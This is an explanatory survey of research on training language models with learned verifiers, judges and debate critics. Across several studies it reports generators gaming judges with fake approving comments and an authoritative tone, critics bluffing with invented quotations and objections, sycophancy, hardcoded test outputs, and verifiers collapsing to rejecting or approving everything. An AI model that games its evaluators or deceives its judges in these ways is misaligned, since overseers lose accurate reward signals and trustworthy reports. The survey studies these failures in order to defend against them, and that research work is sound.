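A judge can also become less accurate without any gaming. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on answers from four weaker, mostly older models and tested them on answers from five stronger ones. No generator trained against a judge. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the stronger models solved 42% to 50%. The judge was given one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one.

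Singh and colleagues tried three judge models and three training methods. In all nine combinations, the judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The main problem seems to be the mismatch between the answers a judge learned from and the answers it grades, rather than stronger models making mistakes that are harder to spot. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on those answers than on the weaker models' in eight of the nine combinations.

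Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. For two of the three judge models, continuing to train an old judge on the new answers worked almost as well as training a new one from scratch. But new answers to the same questions are not enough, because most judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points.

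These losses are far too small to explain a collapse like the one with the frozen judge in *Cooper*, but they give developers a reason to update a verifier even when the generator has found no loophole. They also make gaming harder to detect, since a small gap between reward and accuracy could come from an outdated judge instead.

### A verifier that scores each step

In *RL Tango*, Zha, Gao and colleagues (2025) alternated between training a generator and a verifier, with three generator updates for every verifier update. Both were 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with separate weights. The generator started from a version specialised in maths, so it was initially better at maths than the verifier.

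The verifier marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole. It is rewarded for a final verdict that matches the known answer and for following the required format. The generator receives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each of its K steps, it also receives +1/K if the verifier marks the step correct and −1/K if not. Suppose the generator counts the multiples of 3, counts the multiples of 5, and adds the two counts to get 53, which is wrong. An accurate verifier accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, so the generator receives +1/3, +1/3 and −1/3 for its steps and 0 for its final answer.

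The algorithm adjusts each type of reward relative to its group, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, and then combines the two as

- A = (1 − α)·A_answer + α·A_steps

where α is the verifier's weight. With GRPO, the group-based algorithm in the main comparison, α starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001. Zha and colleagues wanted the step rewards to guide exploration early on, and reduced them later partly to limit reward hacking.

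Early in training, when α is 0.1, the verifier can matter as much as the answer key, because A_steps at any point in a solution is the sum of the adjusted rewards for all the steps still to come. If a solution has ten steps, each with an adjusted reward of +1, its opening words receive 0.1 × 10 = 1 from the verifier, compared with 0.9 from an adjusted answer reward of +1. Once α reaches 0.001, the same ten steps contribute only 0.01.

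After 200 generator updates, the generator's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for a generator trained on the answer key alone. The verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in maths solutions, while a standard Qwen model of the same size scored 32.6. The verifier's marks for individual steps, which set part of the generator's reward, had no labels of their own, so they apparently improved as a by-product of training the verifier on its final verdict.

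### The collapse to "always incorrect"

In early versions of the training, the verifier quickly learned to reject everything because most of the generator's first solutions were wrong. This behavior is hard to unlearn because if every sampled verdict on a correct solution is "incorrect", the adjusted rewards are all zero. Training can reinforce accepting correct solutions only if the verifier occasionally accepts one.

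Zha and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to verdicts on the rarer kind of solution, correct or wrong. Each verdict's weight was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind. If 10% of solutions are correct, a verdict on a correct solution counts three times as much as one on a wrong solution, so correct solutions carry a quarter of the total weight instead of a tenth. The weighting has to take effect before the collapse is complete, because after that the adjusted rewards are zero and multiplying them by three changes nothing. Zha and colleagues also trained the verifier alone for 40 steps before using it to guide the generator. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* corrects the same imbalance more simply, by training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

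Updating a verifier on ground truth doesn't guarantee that it will learn to verify. A verifier rewarded against known answers can end up rejecting everything, without colluding with the generator, because its reward happened to favour that response. The auditor in the solver–auditor experiment fell silent for the same reason.

### Whether the updates protected Tango from gaming

Zha and colleagues tested what the verifier's learning contributed on a simpler task, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model joins the last letters of a list of words and a program can check every step. When they froze the verifier, the generator made no progress for the first 20 training steps. It then improved as α shifted weight to the answer key, but still ended less accurate than a generator trained without any verifier. The generator reached the highest accuracy when both models kept learning.

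This shows that a poor verifier can do harm, but the harm doesn't look like gaming. The frozen verifier's inaccurate marks misdirected the generator from the start, rather than after an initial improvement. The frozen verifier also had only brief training in the task and its format, so the experiment compared a verifier that stays bad with one that gets better. Freezing a copy of the fully trained verifier would better test whether constant updates are necessary.

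Zha and colleagues argue that their verifier resists gaming partly because it samples its verdicts as text, which makes them somewhat random. This randomness probably offers little protection, because over thousands of samples training follows the average reward. A kind of bad step that the verifier accepts 80% of the time still receives 60% of the full reward on average (0.8 − 0.2).

The direct evidence is limited. On the letter task, the verifier's marks for individual steps became more accurate during training, which is reassuring. The maths problems had no correctness labels for steps, so Zha and colleagues could not track whether the generator was earning rewards for bad steps. The rise in maths accuracy rules out serious damage from gaming, but later training depended almost entirely on the answer key. A run that kept α high throughout would have been a harder test.

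### One model as generator and verifier

Unlike Tango, *V1* trains a single model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. For each problem, the model writes four programs and makes four pairwise comparisons, scoring both programs in each. The generator gets a reward of 1 for a program that passes all the tests, and the verifier's reward is higher the closer its scores are to the test results. *V1* describes two ways the generator and verifier can "collude" in naive versions of this training, raising their reward without getting better at either task.

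In the "safe bet" collapse, the verifier gives every program a middling score. Let v be its score on a scale from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest reward is 1 − |v − y|, and the explanation in *V1* is that a score of 0.5 minimises the risk of being very wrong. But suppose a program is correct with probability p. The expected reward is

- p·v + (1 − p)·(1 − v) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·v

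which is a straight line in v. If p is above ½ the best score is 1, if p is below ½ the best score is 0, and at exactly ½ all scores earn the same. A middle score is therefore never strictly best. It only has the least variance, because it earns 0.5 whatever the truth is. The explanation would suit a squared penalty better. Under 1 − (v − y)², the best score is v = p, so an unsure verifier should indeed answer 0.5.

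A verifier could still get stuck hedging with middle scores. *V1* compares each verdict's reward with the average over a batch of different problems. If an untrained verifier is confidently wrong more often than confidently right, the average is below 0.5, so a middle score counts as better than average. Training then favours hedging for a while, even though a confident verdict in the other direction would earn more. If the verifier comes to hedge every time, all rewards are equal and it stops learning, much like a verifier that rejects everything. This collapse is plausible early in training, but the reward doesn't favour it in the long run.

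*V1* fixes this by rewarding the verifier only when its score is within 0.2 of the correct value. If a program is equally likely to be right or wrong, a middle score now earns nothing, while a score of 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average. This removes the trap, but it also means the verifier is never rewarded for expressing doubt.

### How a generator could come to write empty programs

The other failure that *V1* describes is that the generator writes empty or obviously wrong programs, which the verifier can easily reject for a high reward. The paper attributes this to training the verifier on pairs in which both programs are wrong. This is puzzling because the generator's own reward comes from tests that an empty program fails. In the method as described, the verifier's reward also applies only to the text of the verdict, with the programs as fixed input, so the generator gets no credit for making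 a program easy to judge.

Shared weights could still connect the verifier and the generator, because training a model to verify changes how it solves problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge its own answers used an average of 1,152 tokens per solution on six maths benchmarks. The same model trained to solve problems used 4,458. The first model's accuracy was 38.4% and the second's was 38.9%. This side effect was useful, but one as large could also be harmful.

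The damage could then be hard to reverse. If all four programs for a problem fail, the generator learns nothing. This happens on 66% of problems when each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and on 92% when the chance is 2%. The verifier still earns reward for rejecting pairs of wrong programs, and its updates keep changing the shared weights. This would explain why a decline continues once it has begun. It doesn't explain why the programs become empty and not just bad, so "collude" at best describes the result.

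*V1* avoids the problem by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. This should help even if the paper's explanation is wrong, because it stops the verifier from updating on the problems where the generator has nothing to learn from.

The paper does not show a training run for either failure. The closest evidence is a remark in an appendix that removing the 0.2 threshold made the quality of the *solutions* collapse in a variant that scores one program at a time. The safe-bet explanation concerns only the verifier, so this too suggests that damage spreads through the shared weights. *V1* also mentions a collapse that occurred when the model was not instructed to keep its reasoning out of the code. It filled its programs with comments until they reached the length limit and earned no reward. Measuring the share of empty programs and the spread of the verifier's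 scores during training would resolve much of the uncertainty about these failures.

With both remedies in place, learning to verify helped the generator. The *V1* model solved more problems on the first attempt than a model trained only to write programs, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests, another set of contest problems. Training the verifier on the model's current programs also gave better results than training it on programs collected beforehand, which fits the evidence that judges go out of date.

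### When the shared model's own verdict is the reward

A shared model can raise its reward much more directly if its own verdicts determine that reward. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and mentioning Paris. The model wrote a response and then judged it against a checklist, and its reward was the share of items it considered satisfied. After 400 steps, the reward had gone up, but the model's accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%.

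Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". Every update also changes the verifier, and in this run the model seems to have learned to judge leniently more easily than it learned to write better responses. The model is also likely to be overconfident about the responses it writes most easily.

*Soft-SVeRL* counters the collapse by training the verifier on old and new labelled examples and penalising it for accepting responses that fail. The verifiers in *V1* and Tango already lose reward for accepting wrong answers, which protects against the same collapse. Tango's verifier instead collapsed toward rejecting everything. The difference makes sense, since a verifier scored on its accuracy drifts toward whichever verdict is more often right, while one whose approval is the reward drifts toward approval.

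In runs with a learned verifier and stable training, checklists raised IFEval accuracy by up to 11.1 points without using the benchmark's own checks as a reward, so the checklists themselves were not the problem. But they give partial credit to incomplete responses, so a verifier that often overlooks failures can still reward poor work.

### Provers that try to fool the verifier

A verifier that trains only on the generator's ordinary answers may not encounter a loophole until the generator has found it. Developers can look for loopholes earlier by training another model to cheat, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small verifier learns to predict whether solutions are correct. Two provers earn reward when the verifier accepts their solutions, the "helpful" prover for correct solutions and the "sneaky" prover for wrong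 ones. In the counting problem, the sneaky prover would write the most convincing argument it could for an answer such as 53. The process repeats in rounds, so the verifier keeps learning from new attempts to fool it.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. People checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as its training progressed, and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Writing for a small verifier can therefore make correct work easier for people to check. But the sneaky prover also learned to mislead people who had played no part in its training, even as the verifier became more robust, so it had evidently learned more than one verifier's quirks.

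A sneaky prover must work out the right answer before it can be wrong on purpose. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) removes this step by giving the sneaky prover the correct answer. The paper also splits the helpful prover's job between a solver, which finds the answer, and a "translator", which turns it into an argument that the verifier can check, so that learning to write clearly need not make the solver less accurate.

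The paper proves that when the verifier in this game commits to its strategy first, then at equilibrium the translator faithfully presents the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts good arguments for correct answers but not arguments for wrong ones. As in the solver–auditor game, training may not reach this equilibrium.

### Adversarial reward auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberate exploits to protect a reward model trained on human preferences. In the first stage, a model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model, which is kept frozen. A small classifier called the Auditor learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor flags an answer as a likely exploit, so each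 adapts to the other.

In the second stage, the Auditor is frozen and an ordinary model trains on the reward

- R·A^γ

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets the severity. In one test, the reward model gave genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so its score alone could hardly separate them. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%.

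Beigi and colleagues measured three kinds of gaming. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Length bias means writing longer answers because the reward model scores them higher. Code gaming means exploiting visible tests, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into the program. They used GPT-4 to identify the programs that exploited the tests. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

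| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward filtered by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Filtering the reward did not make the model less capable. It passed 38.4% of held-out programming tests on the first attempt, compared with 37.1% after training on the original reward. Most of the improvement seems to come from the Hacker's examples, although Beigi and colleagues emphasise the Auditor's constant filtering. Simply retraining the reward model on those examples achieved 79% of the Auditor's reduction in sycophancy and 64% of its reduction in code gaming.

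The protection is also incomplete, as 18.4% is far above the original 3.8%. Because the Auditor no longer learns in the second stage, a model could eventually find exploits the Auditor misses. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to keep catching exploits because the Hacker attacked it harder than ordinary training would. That is reasonable for short runs, but frozen judges in earlier experiments sometimes failed only after hundreds of steps. The method also relies on some ground truth, since Beigi and colleagues checked the Auditor's examples of good answers against measures of real task performance.

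### Gaming that spreads to other tasks

Training a Hacker only to game programming tasks also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it only on sycophancy likewise raised the rate at which it gamed programming tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

The Hacker may have learned a general tendency to satisfy whatever evaluates it. That would be worrying for co-trained teams, because a generator that learned to game its verifier in one task might then try to please users or other agents. Loss of competence could also explain part of the result. The sycophancy test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, and training on cheats might have made the Hacker less competent and therefore more likely to give way. A control model trained on the same programming problems with an honest reward would help distinguish these explanations. Loss of competence is a weaker explanation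 for the reverse effect, since writing expected outputs into a program is a fairly specific strategy.

The Auditor's skill carried over less well. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect length bias, and one trained on length bias could detect sycophancy, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for transfer between code gaming and either of the other two were only 0.55 to 0.62. When Beigi and colleagues used an Auditor trained on code gaming to filter rewards, sycophancy fell from 72.4% to 54.8%, while an Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced it to 38.4%. Developers who train a detector on code gaming could therefore miss much of the sycophancy that occurs alongside it.

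## Experiments that add an opposing critic

The sneaky prover and the Hacker expose a verifier's weaknesses, but both methods relied on some correctness labels. Arrangement (d), in which a critic argues against the generator's answer before a judge decides, can be used without such labels. But the critic's reward also depends on the judge, so the critic too could learn to mislead it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models through debate in 2018. Most early experiments tested only whether debate helps a judge, without training the debaters, and the results were mixed, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict is the reward.) The first debates between people did not significantly help judges answer questions about long texts, but later work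 with strong human debaters found a benefit. Debates between models helped in a 2024 study where the debaters had information the judge lacked.

In *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also trained the debaters. Each reading question had two possible answers, and a debater had to defend the wrong one half the time. The judge became more accurate. But because the debaters were assigned their answers, they couldn't give better ones, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a generator to do its task.

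### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths problems, using the same weights for the generator and the critic. The generator writes a solution, the critic replies to it, and a judge decides whether the solution's final answer is correct. The generator and critic can reason privately before they write, but the judge sees only their finished text.

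The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen and has no access to the answer key. It solves about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The generator's accuracy starts slightly below that and soon exceeds it. This setup simulates a future in which developers use an older model to supervise a newer one.

The judge votes eight times on each exchange. The generator's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic's is the remaining share, so if the generator wins six votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to 1, the generator and critic can't both gain from the same verdict, which removes the incentive for the kind of collusion that Tirole described. The critic also loses reward if it exceeds a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

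For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one generator with the same judge but no critic, and another with the answer key. On held-out problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with the answer key. The critic therefore recovered this share of the gap between the judge and the answer key:

- (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This share is a rough estimate because Kenton and colleagues trained with the answer key only once, compared with three runs of judge-only training and four of debate training. The share would have been about 37% if that run had peaked a point higher, and about 57% if it had peaked a point lower.

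With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while reward kept rising, but adding a critic kept accuracy near its highest value. This matters more than the two-point gain because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

Kenton and colleagues also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to correctness, and it falls when the judge accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. The judge's MCC fell steadily in the judge-only runs but stayed stable for much longer in the runs with a critic.

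Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep training stable, and used only about half of each batch to train the generator's solutions. A generator that changes more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so the delay may not be entirely due to the critic. A judge-only run at the lower learning rate would show how much of it was. Slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

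### How the generator gamed the judge

In the judge-only runs, the generator learned to add comments to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of a critic, which its instructions told it to expect even though there was none. About 90% of solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The generator also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

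In one published example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. The problem is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

The generator assumed that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch. Each of the first seven letters is then either typed already or still in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters are typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704.

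Much of the solution was imagined approval, including remarks that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic easy to follow. Near the end, it repeated a phrase about being rewarded. The judge accepted the solution but evidently hadn't followed the argument closely, because the judge's summary had letter 9 typed last, while the solution had it typed first.

During training, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly just repeated the generator's steps. The judge's weights never changed, so its replies changed only because the generator had learned to write solutions that the judge hardly checked.

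The gaming also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, the gap between training and held-out reward widened a lot for the generator trained on the answer key, but only a little for the one trained on the judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. A trick that the generator learns on a few questions could therefore work on many others.

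### What the critic changed

The generator trained with a critic did not show the same gaming late in training, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Some of the critic's objections were sound. In one example, the generator was minimising an expression, found a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach that bound. The critic objected that no positive numbers achieve it. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and correctly rejected the answer.

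Other objections were quibbles, for instance over whether the problem was about real or complex numbers. These sometimes got a few votes but rarely a majority.

Kenton and colleagues paired generators and critics from slightly different stages of one training run to see when learning stopped. The generator improved consistently against its opponents for about the first 40% of training, and the critic for about the first 25%. After that, their win rates were fairly stable and showed no clear cycles, whereas the solver–auditor game allows endless cycling.

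In preliminary experiments, using a frozen critic instead of a trained one worked no better than using the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator. They give few details of these runs, so the frozen critics could have failed for other reasons, such as being poorly matched to the task.

Two simpler remedies also failed. Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, but the generator gamed this judge even faster. They also asked for solutions in short numbered steps, which lowered the peak and worsened the later decline.

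### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, the generator began gaming this judge sooner than it had the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and adding a further round in which the generator could answer the critic helped more. With the extra round, accuracy was nearly the same as with the standard judge and a critic alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the extra round made no difference because the critic already kept the judge's verdicts stable.

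The arguments became worse. With the weak judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The generator's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations. But the judge returned to the mathematical details when it read both sides, and the generator's first answers improved. The extra round apparently helped because it let the generator expose the critic's many false objections.

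### The gaming moves to the critic

Without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer replies, which the judge favoured. It won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the blog post that accompanies the paper. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the generator must write a solution that withstands any attack. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and methods, the critic will game the judge unless developers restrict it.

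The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, and the reward explains why. If the critic admits that the generator's answer is correct, the judge's eight votes probably all go to the generator and the critic gets nothing. If the critic invents an objection that wins one of the eight votes, it gets 0.125. Training compares different replies to the same solution, so it favours the invented objection.

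Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that change the answer. They told others to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Both kinds of critic ended up behaving the same way.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and rewarded the critic for classifying the generator's answers correctly according to the answer key. The critic learned to do this reasonably well, so an inability to recognise correct solutions doesn't explain its bluffing. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes are too noisy or that the judge rarely changes its verdict.

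Word limits reduce how much persuasive text the critic can write, but they don't make the critic honest. With a 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy remained stable. A short limit also prevents the critic from properly explaining subtle errors.

It isn't clear how developers would choose the limit for a task with no answer key. A critic that wins almost every time is an obvious warning sign, even without ground truth. But a critic that wins 60% of the time could be facing a poor generator or fooling the judge, and developers can't tell which from the win rate alone.

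### Accuracy can rise while the judge rejects correct answers

In a smaller debate experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both generator and critic on competition maths, with a frozen Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The generator became more accurate and did better than one trained with the judge alone. After about 50 training steps, however, the judge rejected more and more of the generator's correct answers.

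The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the version where the critic spoke twice, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then condemned it in its final message, when the generator could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

An example with made-up numbers shows how accuracy can rise anyway. Suppose half of the generator's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 15% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.10. After the training algorithm subtracts this average, a correct answer receives +0.05 on average and a wrong one −0.05, so training still makes correct answers more likely.

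A lenient judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones gives the same adjusted rewards as the harsh judge. The judge–truth gap is −40 points with the harsh judge and +40 points with the lenient one, but the MCC is 0.17 for both. The average direction of training depends on the difference between a judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, not on its overall accuracy.

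The harsh judge slows the generator's learning. When four of eight answers to a question are correct, the judge rejects all eight about 43% of the time, and the generator then learns nothing from that question. Training would favour wrong answers if the critic's attacks worked better on correct answers than on wrong ones, for example if the judge accepted 15% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. This could happen if the generator learned to write vague wrong answers that gave the critic little to attack.

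The experiment is only weak evidence that debate still works when a critic is dishonest. The reported training curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers had refined the instructions for debate more than those for the judge-only comparison. With the stronger judge, debate had no clear advantage. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the task was nearly too easy for the model, and they think the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to compensate.

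Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they instructed the critic to mislead the weak judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the generator's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

### Objections that an outside check can test

A critic is less able to bluff if it must make a claim that something other than the judge can test. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to name one specific error in the generator's output, which an external validator then checks. If the error is real, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

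Wu and colleagues added an opposing critic in experiments on short biographies and programs. For a biography, the critic gives the number of a sentence and states the claim it considers false in at most eight words. A validator first checks that the sentence makes that claim, so the critic can't invent one, and then checks the claim against Wikipedia.

To test a program, the critic supplies one input but not the expected output. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input and compares the results. In one example, the program was supposed to resize a grid of pixels. Before training, the critic tested it on an empty grid, which revealed nothing. After training, the critic chose a filled two-by-two grid to be enlarged to three-by-three, which showed that the program erased the existing pixels.

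Emphatic language doesn't help the critic under this rule because tone doesn't affect the validator's result. Suppose the generator correctly answers 47 in the counting problem. To attack the answer, the critic has to dispute a specific claim, perhaps that there are 6 multiples of 15 up to 100. A program confirms that there are 6, so the critic earns no reward. In the debate experiments, a false objection could still earn reward if it sounded convincing.

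The critic must also name an error every time. It can't fall silent to avoid penalties, as the auditor did in the solver–auditor experiment.

Checking one well-chosen claim instead of every claim also reduced the number of checks, from 439,000 to 77,000, when training an 8-billion-parameter model to write eight-sentence biographies. After this training, 88.9% of the model's facts were correct, compared with 65.3% before it. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7%, and training with a reward model that judged each biography as a whole, with no factual check, reached 72.3%. In programming, the method raised the average benchmark score of an instruction-tuned model from 55.1 to 56.6.

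Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows the average number of facts per biography for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

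The validator is clearly essential, since random verdicts made the biographies slightly worse. The case for training the critic is less clear. The generator did evade the frozen critic by writing fewer facts, as Wu and colleagues argue, but it also eliminated about two-thirds of its errors. The trained critic led to 3.8 more correct facts and 1.1 more wrong ones per biography than the frozen critic, which most readers would probably consider a good trade. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the generator scored 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

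How often the critics found real errors is better evidence. In programming, the frozen critic's success rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% during training, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The frozen critic was probably missing errors that a trained one would have found. A drop in the generator's errors probably doesn't explain the difference, because the generator paired with the trained critic scored at least as well.

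A critic could still game the validator. A language model wrote the reference solutions, which were filtered with tests, so the critic could earn reward by finding inputs on which a reference solution is wrong. It could also learn to attack true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention. These weaknesses are narrower than a judge's bias toward confident prose, and developers can fix them by improving the validator.

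The method's larger limitation is that it needs claims that can be checked. Wu and colleagues expect it to work for stories and scientific writing, but they didn't test this. A validator that can check a date or a citation in a research plan can't easily check whether the plan is worth carrying out.

### When a critic helps without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found a benefit from frozen critics, whereas Kenton and colleagues found none. The group used best-of-n sampling instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then calculate the effect of selecting solutions or critiques more strictly.

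On programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique of each solution prevented this. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques did not measurably change accuracy. A rebuttal round improved results in programming and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but made them worse on formal proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, which could be too few to detect a modest benefit from stronger critiques.

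The results are compatible with those from DeepMind. Best-of-n selection picks among solutions the model would have written anyway, so the generator has no chance to learn a way around the critic. It does have that chance over a long training run, which fits the declining success of the frozen critic in *RLAC*. A frozen critic may therefore help at first and become less useful as the generator adapts.

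Arcadia Alignment also found that on half of the ten programming problems, the best critiques helped because they contained a numerical counterexample. One program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique of this program contained no counterexample, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique used the example of a tree with a centre and two branches, each one step long. It stated that the correct average was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the judge's estimate fell to 0%.

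The correct average is 5, because the walk takes 1 step to reach one end and then, on average, 4 more to reach the other. The critique correctly identified that the formula fails, but its own figure was also wrong, and the judge didn't detect this. This shows why *RLAC* has the critic supply only a test input. A validator with a correct reference program would have found the program's error regardless of the critic's figure.

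In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when a critic improves a judge's verdicts, also without any training. In their comparison condition, the generator argued for its own answer unopposed. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the generator. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers.

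| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The range in the first row comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. In the three pairings with a clear benefit, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Neither was true of the other two pairings. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge often just summarised the disagreement. Both conditions failed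 together and there were only five pairings, so it is hard to say which matters more.

Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A developer would most want to reduce this error before using the judge's verdict as a reward.

Rebuttals rarely changed a verdict in the three successful pairings and made no measurable difference to the judge's score, although they helped DeepMind's weak judge. The critics probably explain why the results differed. Elasky and colleagues did not reward their critics for winning, and those critics mostly erred by failing to object, so rebuttals had few false objections to answer. If training teaches a critic to object to everything, its objections no longer help the judge tell good answers from bad, and a judge that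 accepts them without checking will reject both.

### Whether a dishonest critic matters

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable because, after training, developers keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. The critic's purpose is to challenge the solution, and it succeeds if the generator learns to write correct solutions that withstand the challenge.

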